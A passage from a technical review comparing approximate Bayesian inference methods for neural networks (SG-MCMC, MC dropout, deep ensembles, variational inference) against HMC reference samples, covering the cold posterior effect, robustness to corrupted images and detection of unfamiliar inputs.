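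where j runs over the classes. Suppose HMC gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and another method gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0. The differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.2. That is the amount of probability one would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. The two methods agree on the first class, so agreement does not register the difference.

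The table gives the results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. Mean-field variational inference fits an independent Gaussian to each weight. The deep ensemble had 50 networks, and SGLD ran for 10,000 passes through the data.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 89.6 | 94.0 | 0.074 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 |
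| SGHMC | 89.4 | 92.0 | 0.109 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 |
| Cyclical SGHMC, rescaled for each weight | 87.5 | 91.0 | 0.111 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 |
| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 |

Any kind of averaging removes much of the distance between a single network and HMC. The differences among the samplers and the deep ensemble are much smaller. The paper's text reports a lower total variation for the deep ensemble than for SGLD and SGHMC, but its table shows the reverse. The samplers also matched the spread of HMC's predictive entropies better, while the deep ensemble, the variational method and the single network were more confident than HMC.

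The first row shows how far the HMC chains are from one another. Perfect chains of unlimited length would have a total variation of zero, so 0.074 is a rough measure of the noise and error in the reference. The gap between cyclical SGHMC and the deep ensemble is only 0.016. Because total variation is a distance, their order is guaranteed for the exact posterior only if the pooled HMC predictions lie within half that gap, or 0.008, of the exact ones. The order may hold anyway, but it can't be confirmed from the table alone. The gap between cyclical SGHMC and one ordinary network is 0.091, so it would take a much larger error in the reference to reverse their order.

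### Did the HMC chains converge?

Izmailov and colleagues checked their chains with R-hat, a standard diagnostic that compares the variance of the pooled samples from all chains with the average variance within each chain. R-hat is close to 1 when the chains explore the same region and rises when they stay in different ones. For the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, about 91% of R-hat values were below 1.1. R-hat was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different distributions over the weights.

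The paper acknowledges that no one can be sure an MCMC method has converged, because most of the posterior's probability may lie in regions the chains never found. It concludes that the chains did not mix perfectly in the weights, but that there was no evidence of poor mixing in the predictions.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) later found such evidence in the released samples. All three chains predicted the same class on 90% of the ordinary test images, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corrupted image. To see how much of the disagreement was due to the limited number of samples, the paper also built artificial chains by resampling the first one, and these agreed on more than 94% of the images in every test. The real chains therefore differ by more than sampling noise, which suggests that further chains would produce kinds of predictions that the first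 three missed.

Poor mixing in the weights could also cause an error that all the chains share. The posterior probability of a region of weight space depends on the region's volume as well as the posterior density there. If simple functions take up far more of weight space than complicated ones, they should dominate the average. Chains that move easily between regions but spend the wrong proportion of time in each could give too much influence to small regions whose networks generalise badly. The chains' predictions might still look alike, and R-hat would not reveal the problem because it only compares the chains with each other.

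Disagreement in the weights does not prove this happened. Swapping two hidden units and all their connections changes the weights but not the function. Two chains can therefore be in different copies of the same region and still sample the right functions. R-hat does not distinguish this harmless disagreement from harmful disagreement. The HMC predictions are probably the best available approximation for a network of this size, but it would be a mistake to treat them as exact.

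### MC dropout against HMC

*Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2019) compared dropout and both basic SG-MCMC methods with HMC on small artificial problems. One was a regression problem with 80 training points in two outer regions and only two points in the wide region between them. The network had one hidden layer of 50 ReLU units. The table shows each method's test error, the share of test points inside its 95% intervals, and the average width of those intervals.

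| Method | Error | Points inside the interval (%) | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.85 | 86 | 1.79 |
| SGHMC | 1.18 | 86 | 2.62 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.90 | 84 | 1.50 |
| SGLD | 0.86 | 75 | 1.37 |
| MC dropout | 1.45 | 60 | 1.64 |

Dropout's intervals were nearly as wide as HMC's on average, yet they missed 40% of the points, partly because dropout's predictions were less accurate. The intervals may also have been wide in the wrong places, since Foong and colleagues proved that dropout's variance cannot peak between two groups of data in this kind of network. Yao and colleagues concluded that SGHMC's predictions were the most similar to HMC's across their experiments, although SGHMC tended to overstate the uncertainty. They also concluded that SGLD drastically understated it.

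The next large test was a competition at the NeurIPS 2021 machine-learning conference that scored entries by their closeness to HMC samples. The organisers' report, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), lists SG-MCMC, variational methods and deep ensembles among the supplied baselines, but not MC dropout. There were hundreds of submissions, and all the winning entries covered several peaks of the posterior.

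The winning team later published its method and the leading scores in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024). The method, an ensemble of networks that each have their own Gaussian distribution over the weights, had a total variation distance of 0.198 on CIFAR-10. The runner-up had 0.219 and combined SGLD with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights visited during ordinary training. These distances are not comparable with those in the table for ResNet-20, which are about half as large, because the competition required a different network for CIFAR-10, based on the older AlexNet design (organisers' page, *neurips bdl competition*, 2021).

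In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) compared a single dropout network with the released HMC samples for ResNet-20. They put dropout after every layer at a rate of 0.1 and averaged 50 forward passes. Their ensembles usually had five members.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Agreement with HMC (%) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 92.5 | 90.6 | 0.172 |
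| Deep ensemble | 94.4 | 92.3 | 0.144 |
| MC dropout | 92.7 | 92.0 | 0.132 |
| SWAG | 92.1 | 91.0 | 0.130 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 94.1 | 93.0 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of SWAG models | 94.0 | 92.7 | 0.107 |

One dropout network was closer to HMC in total variation than a deep ensemble that takes several times as much training. The ensemble was slightly ahead on agreement. Dropout did much better here than the small regression problems would suggest, possibly because those problems test uncertainty in regions with little or no data, while ordinary test images resemble the training images.

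Balabanov, Mehlig and Linander (2022), in *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles*, came closer still with an ensemble of 50 dropout networks, each run once with one random mask. Its total variation from HMC was 0.080 and its agreement 94.1%, almost the same as one HMC chain compared with the others. An ensemble without dropout had 0.100 and 92.5%. They point out that the dropout ensemble was also closer to HMC than the published SG-MCMC results. However, they chose the dropout rates to match HMC, which on a new problem would require running HMC first. On CIFAR-100, the dropout ensemble had a total variation of 0.222 and the ordinary ensemble 0.298, so the improvement was smaller than the remaining error.

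Details of training seem to matter as much as the choice of method. The distance between a deep ensemble and HMC was 0.100, 0.115 and 0.144 in these three studies. The single network that Seligmann and colleagues trained was nine percentage points more accurate than the one in the original comparison, so their training must have been quite different. Their figure of 0.132 for MC dropout therefore does not show that dropout is worse than SGLD, which scored 0.110 in the original study. Neither they nor Balabanov and colleagues ran SG-MCMC. Among these direct comparisons, only Yao and colleagues tested a single dropout network and SG-MCMC under the same conditions. They used small problems, and SGHMC was clearly closer to HMC than dropout was.

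### Deep ensembles as approximate inference

A deep ensemble does about as well as SGLD in the original comparison. Balabanov and colleagues explain this by deriving ensemble training from variational inference. They take the approximating distribution q to be a mixture of K very narrow Gaussians, one centred on the weights wₖ of each member. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/λ, the divergence from the prior is

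KL(q ‖ prior) = (λ/2K) Σₖ ‖wₖ‖² − log K + repulsion + constant

The first term is ordinary weight decay, averaged over the members. The repulsion term penalises members that are almost identical, and is negligible when the Gaussians are narrow and the members differ. The data-fit term is the average of the members' ordinary losses. Training each network separately with weight decay, which is how people train deep ensembles, can therefore minimise the whole objective.

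The −log K term is the reward for having more members, and with 50 members that reward is only 3.9. Dropout adds the entropy term that Gal and colleagues used to learn dropout rates. This term grows with the number of units. At a dropout rate of 0.1, it is 0.33 per unit, or 325 for a layer of 1,000 units. By this criterion, an ensemble of dropout networks should approximate the posterior better than one without dropout. But Balabanov and colleagues warn that the criterion does not directly track accuracy or calibration. In their test on a small two-dimensional problem, ensembles with ordinary dropout were further from HMC than ensembles without it.

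Adding members to a deep ensemble also does not make it converge to the exact posterior. Suppose the posterior has two peaks, one with 90% of the probability and one with 10%, and training from a random start reaches each half the time. Even a very large ensemble will give the peaks about equal weight. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) notes more generally that neither deep ensembles nor MC dropout can reach the true posterior, even in an infinite limit. HMC and SG-MCMC with shrinking step sizes can reach it, at least in theory.

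### Posterior temperature

So far the target has been the posterior itself, but many SG-MCMC papers sample from a sharpened version of it. The tempered posterior is

p_T(w | D) ∝ [ p(D | w) p(w) ]^(1/T)

where T is the temperature. At T = 1 this is the ordinary posterior. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, which concentrates more of its probability on the best-fitting networks. If one setting of the weights has twice the posterior density of another, then at T = 0.1 it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the density. The data count ten times over, as if every training example had occurred ten times, and so does the prior. (Some papers apply the power only to the likelihood.) For a Gaussian posterior, the variance is simply multiplied by T.

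Changing the temperature T in SGLD changes the variance of the injected noise from e to eT and leaves the gradient part of the update the same. As T approaches 0, the noise disappears and SGLD becomes ordinary training, so lowering the temperature moves the method from sampling from the posterior toward training a single network.

Wenzel and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that predictions from the ordinary posterior were worse than those from a single network trained in the usual way. Cooling the posterior to temperatures far below 1 improved predictions considerably, both for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for a network that classifies film reviews. This became known as the cold posterior effect. It was a problem for researchers who had spent years developing better approximations to the posterior, because the posterior itself now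 seemed to predict badly.

Izmailov and colleagues got a different result with HMC. On the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of all the temperatures they tried. On CIFAR-10, HMC at T = 1 was more accurate than a deep ensemble. When they reran the original code without data augmentation, the benefit of cooling disappeared. They argue that random shifts and flips give the network more data than the posterior formula counts. The formula treats an image and its altered copies as one example, so the posterior is too spread out, and cooling partly corrects for this.

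Augmentation does not seem to be the whole explanation. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduced the effect with augmentation, a poor prior and curation, each alone. In curation, the makers of a dataset keep only the images whose labels are clear. These labels contain less noise than the model assumes, so each one should count for more. According to *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022), curation explains only part of the effect, and the conditions that produce the effect have been hard to identify.

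The evidence about the prior is also mixed. Izmailov and colleagues varied the width of the Gaussian prior and found that every width they tried beat ordinary training. Three families of prior gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9% on the film reviews. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), a thesis, notes that changing the prior reduced the effect in some other studies but not in all. It argues more generally that the effect occurs only when the ordinary posterior underfits, meaning that it fits the data less closely than it could. Augmentation, curation and an unsuitable prior could all cause underfitting. On this view, cooling is a legitimate Bayesian way to correct a badly specified model.

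The sampler can also be at fault. Noise from small batches spreads the samples out as a higher temperature would, so the chain can be hotter than the temperature the user sets. In the one-weight SGLD example with the larger step size, batch noise alone would keep the variance at more than twice its true value even at T = 0. If cooling such a chain improves its predictions, the improvement may come from cancelling the sampler's error, so it is weak evidence about the posterior.

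### Closeness to the posterior and quality of predictions

Yao and colleagues show that a higher test log-likelihood can accompany a worse approximation to the posterior, although papers often report it as evidence that a new sampler is better. In one of their problems, the training data had a gap in the middle, and the true curve happened to continue smoothly through it. HMC was uncertain in the gap, as the model and prior required. Probabilistic backpropagation, the older variational-style method that Gal and Ghahramani had compared with dropout, made the same average predictions with far too little uncertainty. Yet its log-likelihood was −0.25, higher than HMC's −0.42. The order could have been reversed if the curve had not continued smoothly through the gap.

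The image results show the same conflict. HMC is underconfident on CIFAR-10. In the figures from Seligmann and colleagues, it was right 90.3% of the time with an average confidence of about 83.5%. The ensemble of SWAG models, one of the closest methods to HMC, was right 94.0% of the time with a confidence of about 84%. The deep ensemble was further from HMC partly because it was well calibrated, with accuracy and confidence both at about 94%. Its higher accuracy also limited its agreement with HMC to at most 95.9% of the images, because on at least 4.1% of them it was right and HMC was wrong.

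The deep ensemble was the better choice for someone who wants reliable confidence on images like these, even though it approximated the posterior less well. Closeness to HMC matters more to someone who has reason to trust the model and prior, or who wants to know whether a bad prediction comes from the model or from the approximation. Zhang et al. and Sommer et al. judged their image-classification samplers by accuracy and log-likelihood, and Zhang et al. also lowered the temperature. Their results support using these samplers on similar images, but do not show which one samples the posterior most faithfully.

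## Does a more faithful posterior cope better with corrupted inputs?

A more faithful posterior often does not cope better with corrupted inputs. In the study that produced the HMC reference samples, HMC was as accurate as any method on clean CIFAR-10 images but the least accurate on corrupted ones. The leading explanation is that the training data don't determine some weights, which stay as random in the posterior as they were in the prior, whereas ordinary training pushes them to zero.

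### Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C

CIFAR-10-C tests covariate shift using copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital artefacts such as pixelation, each at five levels of severity. Izmailov and colleagues trained every method on clean images and averaged its accuracy over 16 corruptions and all five levels. The third column gives each method's drop in accuracy from clean images, in percentage points. HMC's agreement with itself is the agreement between one chain and the other two.

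| Method | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | Loss (points) | Agreement with HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 78.8 | 10.5 | 78.0 |
| SGHMC | 78.2 | 11.2 | 79.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 77.0 | 11.5 | 79.3 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 76.4 | 13.2 | 80.9 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 75.4 | 11.1 | 75.5 |
| Cyclical SGHMC, rescaled for each weight | 73.4 | 14.0 | 79.7 |
| One ordinary network | 71.0 | 12.4 | 72.0 |
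| HMC | 70.9 | 18.7 | 86.0 |

Among the four SG-MCMC methods, the two cyclical ones agreed with HMC most often and were the least accurate. But agreement and accuracy were only loosely related. The rescaled cyclical method agreed with HMC less than the other cyclical one, yet it was three points less accurate. Its total variation from HMC was about the same as plain SGHMC's (0.205 against 0.203), although SGHMC was nearly five points more accurate. Four samplers on one network are weak evidence for a general rule, but the drop in HMC's own accuracy is too large to dismiss.

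### One input that is always zero

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) try to explain the drop. They point to the most heavily pixelated images, in which people can still recognise the objects. HMC classified 44% of these images correctly, compared with 69% for a single ordinary network.

Their explanation starts with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image. Give black the value 0, and let u be the weight from one such pixel to a hidden unit. On every training image, the network multiplies u by zero, so the likelihood depends only on the other weights, v. If the prior treats u and v as independent, Bayes' rule gives

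p(u, v | D) ∝ p(D | v) p(v) p(u)

The posterior of u is therefore p(u), its prior, however many images the training set contains.

Suppose the prior on u is a Gaussian with variance 0.01, the value they used for MNIST, so its standard deviation is 0.1. If noise raises the pixel to 3 in a test image, the unit's input shifts by 3u, which has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the same happens to 100 such pixels, the sum of their independent shifts has a standard deviation of 0.1 × 3 × √100 = 3.

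In ordinary training, the data don't affect u either, but weight decay shrinks it at every step. If it shrinks by 0.1% per step, less than 1% of its starting value remains after 5,000 steps. The pixel then has almost no effect on the trained network's output, whatever value it takes.

Averaging over many networks does not cancel the random shifts when the networks use ReLU units. Positive and negative shifts would cancel in a linear model, and Bayesian linear regression does make the same average prediction as the single best estimate. But a ReLU unit outputs 0 for any negative input, which limits how far a negative shift can lower its output. For example, if a unit's input should be −1, its output should be 0. Shifts of +3 in one sampled network and −3 in another give outputs of 2 and 0, which average to 1. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues also proved that, with bounded weights, a bright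 enough pixel can determine a sampled network's predicted class regardless of the rest of the image.

In a sense the posterior is right, since the training data contain no information about what a bright corner pixel means. A person knows that specks in the corner do not turn a 7 into a 1, but an independent Gaussian prior does not include that knowledge. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues argue that a good measure of uncertainty should not collapse on an image that is still easy to recognise, even if Bayesian networks should only flag such images, not classify them. In their CIFAR-10 tests, HMC's log-likelihood and calibration were better on average than a single network's, but much worse than a deep ensemble's under heavy corruption.

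### Linear dependence among inputs

Anyone can delete pixels that are always black. The same problem arises, though, whenever the training inputs obey a linear relation. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value x. A hidden unit receives

w₁x + w₂x = (w₁ + w₂)x

so the data constrain only the sum of the two weights. With independent Gaussian priors of equal variance, the difference w₁ − w₂ is independent of the sum and keeps its prior distribution. If noise then adds d to the first pixel and subtracts d from the second, the unit's input changes by (w₁ − w₂)d, a random amount. Weight decay makes the two weights equal, so in an ordinary network the change is zero.

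In general, if the training images never vary in some direction, the posterior for the matching combination of first-layer weights stays the same as the prior. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so black corners alone don't cause this problem, but a linear relation that holds within every patch the filter covers does.

Natural images seldom obey exact relations, but there are many directions in which they hardly vary. To test whether these directions matter too, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues ranked the directions in MNIST by how much the digits vary along them. In the directions with little variation, the distribution of HMC weights almost exactly matched the prior, while the ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Noise along the 50 directions with the least variation greatly reduced HMC's accuracy but barely changed the ordinary network's.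 The two were similarly robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation.

The theory also predicts which corruptions do harm. Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction, and it was among the worst corruptions for HMC. Moving a digit sideways leaves the small patches unchanged, and convolutional networks sampled with HMC coped well with it. The theory also applies to clean images when the training set is so small that, by chance, some directions don't vary. With 50 training digits, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy and an ordinary network 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

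### A prior that follows the training inputs

Since the fault lies in the prior, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues replaced it. Their EmpCov prior gives the weights into each first-layer unit a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance

aΣ + εI

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance s², the weights have prior variance as² + ε. Where the inputs never vary, only ε remains, so the weights stay close to zero. For the two identical pixels, this forces w₁ and w₂ to be nearly equal. For a convolutional layer, Σ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

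With a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values. On CIFAR-10, HMC with this prior became competitive with an ensemble of ten networks, although a single ordinary network still did better on low-contrast images.

The prior barely helped with fog or extra brightness on MNIST. Those corruptions raise the average pixel value, and if a filter's weights add up to S, brightening every pixel by c shifts the filter's output by cS. A different prior that favours filters with S near zero greatly improved accuracy on both corruptions, but it did not help with Gaussian noise. Whoever chooses the prior therefore has to anticipate the kind of corruption. Cooling the posterior to a temperature of 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but reduced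 accuracy on brightened and striped digits, and it brought little improvement on average.

### Why cruder approximations escape

A deep ensemble avoids the problem because each member is an ordinary trained network whose undetermined weights are near zero, and so is any average of them. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues extend the argument to MC dropout, because its trained weights are also close to a single best estimate and a mask can only set weights to zero, which changes nothing for a weight already at zero. They did not test dropout themselves.

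Mean-field variational inference partly avoids this weakness. When two pixels are always identical, the posterior is narrow for the sum of their weights and wide for the difference. Independent Gaussians cannot represent that shape and end up narrow for both, which protects the network. But for a single pixel that is always zero, they can match the prior exactly, so the network is still vulnerable. The table shows accuracy on MNIST for a network with two fully connected hidden layers.

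| Method | Clean (%) | Gaussian noise (%) | Motion blur (%) | Brightness (%) | Stripes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 98.5 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

Their analysis does not cover SG-MCMC. The noise that SG-MCMC injects should eventually spread weights that the data do not determine across the prior, as HMC does, so an accurate sampler should share HMC's weakness. The cyclical samplers' lower scores on CIFAR-10-C fit this prediction. SGLD's 78.8% accuracy suggests that its approximation errors happen to help, but we cannot tell from accuracy alone which errors help or why.

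### MC dropout on corrupted images

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the standard early comparison in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, applying the same 16 corruptions to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used 128 dropout passes and ensembles of ten networks. The table gives the median of two measures over all the corrupted test sets, and lower is better for both. Calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so it also penalises inaccuracy. Temperature scaling divides a network's class scores by a constant chosen on clean images.

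| Method | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-10 Brier score | ImageNet calibration error | ImageNet Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Dropout before the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.416 | 0.071 | 0.723 |
| MC dropout | 0.034 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

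MC dropout was much better calibrated than an ordinary network on both datasets, but its Brier score was worse on ImageNet. Restricting dropout to the last layer saved most of the computation but lost most of the benefit on CIFAR-10. Ensembles were the most reliable overall, and their lead grew as the corruption became more severe. The ensemble's calibration error exceeded 0.110 on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, compared with 0.174 for dropout. Networks with twice as many filters did no better under medium or heavy corruption, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from size alone. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 test with a different network, shorter training and only four ensemble members or dropout passes, and closely reproduced the results for single networks, dropout and ensembles.

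Seligmann and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for dropout on CIFAR-10-C, using the same ResNet-20 networks they compared with HMC on clean images. The last three columns show results at the highest severity, level 5.

| Method | Accuracy, level 1 (%) | Accuracy, level 5 (%) | Average confidence (%) | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 | 0.310 |
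| Ensemble of SWAG models | 90.0 | 72.8 | 64.6 | 0.228 |
| SWAG | 87.6 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 0.277 |
| One ordinary network | 87.2 | 68.9 | 90.6 | 0.390 |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 89.0 | 66.6 | 73.5 | 0.234 |
| MC dropout | 87.2 | 62.9 | 77.0 | 0.277 |
| HMC | 83.4 | 59.2 | 64.6 | 0 |

MC dropout was as accurate as an ordinary network at level 1 but six points less accurate at level 5. It was still less overconfident at level 5, where its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 14 points, compared with 22 for the ordinary network. The argument about weights near zero explains only why dropout avoids one weakness, and this result suggests that random masks can do harm in some other way. The SWAG rows also show that closeness to HMC need not reduce accuracy. The SWAG ensemble was much closer to HMC than the deep ensemble was, and only half a point less accurate.

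The type of corruption may also matter. *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) used only Gaussian noise from CIFAR-10-C. MC dropout had the highest accuracy of the methods tested at moderate and high severity, perhaps because training with masks prepares a network for noisy signals. Its accuracy still fell from 83.0% at level 1 to 43.9% at level 3 and 17.2% at level 5, compared with 10% for random guessing.

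None of these studies compares dropout directly with SG-MCMC, and differences in training again make scores from separate studies hard to compare. For example, the ordinary network trained by Seligmann and colleagues averaged 78.9% over corruption levels 1, 3 and 5, about the same as SGLD's average over all five levels in the earlier study.

### Shifts from real applications

Blur and noise added by software may not resemble the changes a deployed system meets, so Seligmann and colleagues also used WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, such as wildlife photographs from new camera locations and satellite images from later years. On the image classification tasks, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single models of any kind, though one dropout network was competitive with a deep ensemble on the wildlife photographs. When they adapted a pre-trained language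 model to detect toxic comments, dropout was the least accurate method and ensembles gave no benefit. They suspect that the ensemble members all started from the same pre-trained weights and ended up in the same region.

Another task was to estimate household wealth in African regions from satellite images. In regression, a calibrated 90% interval contains the true value 90% of the time. An ordinary network's intervals contained the true value 38 percentage points less often than they should have, averaged over several interval widths. The shortfall was 32 points for MC dropout, 28 for a deep ensemble and 27 for an ensemble of dropout networks, so all of them were still badly overconfident.

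On a set of tissue images from a different hospital, most of the loss of accuracy came from batch normalisation, which rescaled the new images with averages from the training data, and not from uncertainty about the weights. Using the averages of the new images instead removed the loss entirely.

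## Which method is better at detecting unfamiliar inputs?

In direct comparisons, SG-MCMC has usually detected unfamiliar inputs better than MC dropout, but the size of its lead depends on the test. The lead was around ten points of AUROC on small networks for digit images, with artificially brightened outliers. On ordinary images it was mostly a few points, and dropout sometimes did better. A detector that uses no posterior beat even HMC, so it is unclear whether an exact posterior should be expected to do well at this task.

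### The direct comparison on digits

Kuan-Chieh Wang and colleagues ran the clearest direct comparison of dropout and SGLD in *Adversarial Distillation of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, where they also trained a generator to replace stored SGLD samples. They trained fully connected networks on 50,000 MNIST digits, then mixed test digits with five kinds of unfamiliar image: letters in varied typefaces (notMNIST), handwritten characters from many alphabets (Omniglot), greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and two kinds of random noise. The dropout rate was 0.5, and SGLD ran without dropout at a constant learning rate. Each method used 200 sampled networks.

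They scored the images by mutual information and by vote disagreement, the share of sampled networks whose prediction differs from the most common one. If 150 of the 200 networks classify an image as a 7, its vote disagreement is 0.25. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. A single ordinary network has no disagreement to measure, so its column uses entropy.

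| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | Dropout, mutual information | SGLD, mutual information | Dropout, votes | SGLD, votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| notMNIST | 61.4 | 87.0 | 99.7 | 88.0 | 98.1 |
| Omniglot | 84.0 | 91.4 | 99.9 | 91.5 | 99.0 |
| Greyscale photographs | 59.9 | 89.3 | 99.4 | 90.1 | 97.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 64.2 | 90.9 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 99.6 |
| Uniform noise | 86.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 99.8 |

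SGLD detected unfamiliar inputs better than dropout in every comparison. It also did better with a smaller network of 100 hidden units, scoring 97.8 on notMNIST by mutual information, compared with 83.4 for dropout. With that network, the two methods classified digits about equally well (97.9% for SGLD and 97.3% for dropout), so classification accuracy does not explain the gap.

The networks are tiny by current standards, with fewer than half a million weights. Wang and colleagues also multiplied the unfamiliar images' pixel values by five, because the original task was too easy, with an ordinary network already scoring above 90%. As they increased the multiplier, the ordinary network's detection deteriorated most and SGLD's least, with dropout in between.

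Hein and colleagues' theorem on growing inputs predicts the ordinary network's failure, and the analysis by Kristiadi and colleagues suggests why averaging over weights helps. SGLD and dropout may differ because of pixels that are black in every training digit. The weights on these pixels stay random under SGLD but shrink towards zero in a dropout network. A very bright stroke across these pixels shifts each SGLD network's scores by a different random amount, so the networks disagree. If this explanation is right, the randomness that probably lowers HMC's accuracy on corrupted images would help when the aim is to reject the image. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

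Brightened images are also easy to catch without a neural network. If the digits' pixels range from 0 to 1, rejecting any image with a pixel above 1 would catch nearly all of them. The result also doesn't show that approximating the posterior more accurately improves detection, because SGLD's approximation may be poor. Its burn-in was 500 steps with batches of 100, which is one pass through the data, and its constant learning rate adds bias.

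### The same contest without brightening

In *URSABench*, Vadera, Cobb and colleagues (2020) compared MC dropout with four SG-MCMC samplers. On MNIST, they drew 100 samples per method from a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they drew 50 samples from ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, and used pictures of house numbers. They do not mention brightening the unfamiliar images. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, first for mutual information and then for predictive entropy.

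| Method | MNIST against clothing | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | – / 94.5 | – / 89.2 | – / 76.3 |
| MC dropout | 94.2 / 94.3 | 92.6 / 93.8 | 75.5 / 75.2 |
| SGLD | 86.7 / 94.4 | 94.8 / 94.5 | 77.2 / 80.2 |
| SGHMC | 93.3 / 95.3 | 94.9 / 95.5 | 80.9 / 82.3 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 95.4 / 95.0 | 96.6 / 96.8 | 80.9 / 81.6 |
| Cyclical SGHMC | 92.3 / 93.1 | 92.0 / 94.5 | 79.1 / 82.3 |
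| HMC | 96.6 / 94.6 | – | – |

SGLD's large advantage disappears on MNIST. Measured by mutual information, it scored lower than dropout on average, and its standard deviation was 11 points over five runs, so some runs must have done very badly. The entropy of a single ordinary network's predictions worked as well as almost every other measure. HMC had the highest score, but only when measured by mutual information.

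On the larger networks, all four samplers beat dropout by entropy on both CIFAR datasets. The margin was 0.7 to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and 5 to 7 on CIFAR-100, where dropout did slightly worse than no sampling at all. When the unfamiliar images came from STL-10, another set of small photographs, and CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, dropout scored 80.1% by entropy, ahead of SGLD (78.2%) and SGHMC (78.4%) but behind the two cyclical samplers (82.7% and 83.2%). With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, no method reached 70% against STL-10, but that test is of doubtful value because nine of STL-10's ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10.

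Dropout was at a disadvantage in the CIFAR tests because Vadera and colleagues applied it only before the final layer, at a rate of 0.2. In tests by Ovadia and colleagues, that restriction removed most of dropout's calibration benefit on CIFAR-10. Vadera and colleagues also report no measure of variation between runs for CIFAR, so a gap of one point means little. The cyclical samplers needed about 16 times as much computing time per sample as plain SGLD because they spend most of each cycle moving to a new region. For someone with limited computing resources, Vadera and colleagues suggest dropout or one of the plain samplers.

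In the CIFAR tests, entropy usually detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as mutual information, which agrees with what Christensen and colleagues found for classes absent from training. Mutual information measures disagreement between samples, which an ordinary network cannot provide and which is the reason for drawing extra samples. If entropy works better, part of the benefit of sampling comes from a smoother average prediction, which a deep ensemble also provides.

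Newer work on samplers has not settled which method is better. Sommer and colleagues compared several SG-MCMC methods with deep ensembles and reported AUROC, but their AUROC measures how well a classifier separates the classes it was trained on, not how well it rejects unfamiliar inputs.

### Thirty dropout passes on ImageNet

Small datasets can make detectors look better than they are because the unfamiliar images differ obviously from the familiar ones. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, built a harder test for 525 published classifiers trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They took the unfamiliar images from a larger version of the dataset with about 20,000 further classes, after removing any classes that overlapped with the original 1,000. For instance, they dropped "bear" because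 "brown bear" is an ImageNet class.

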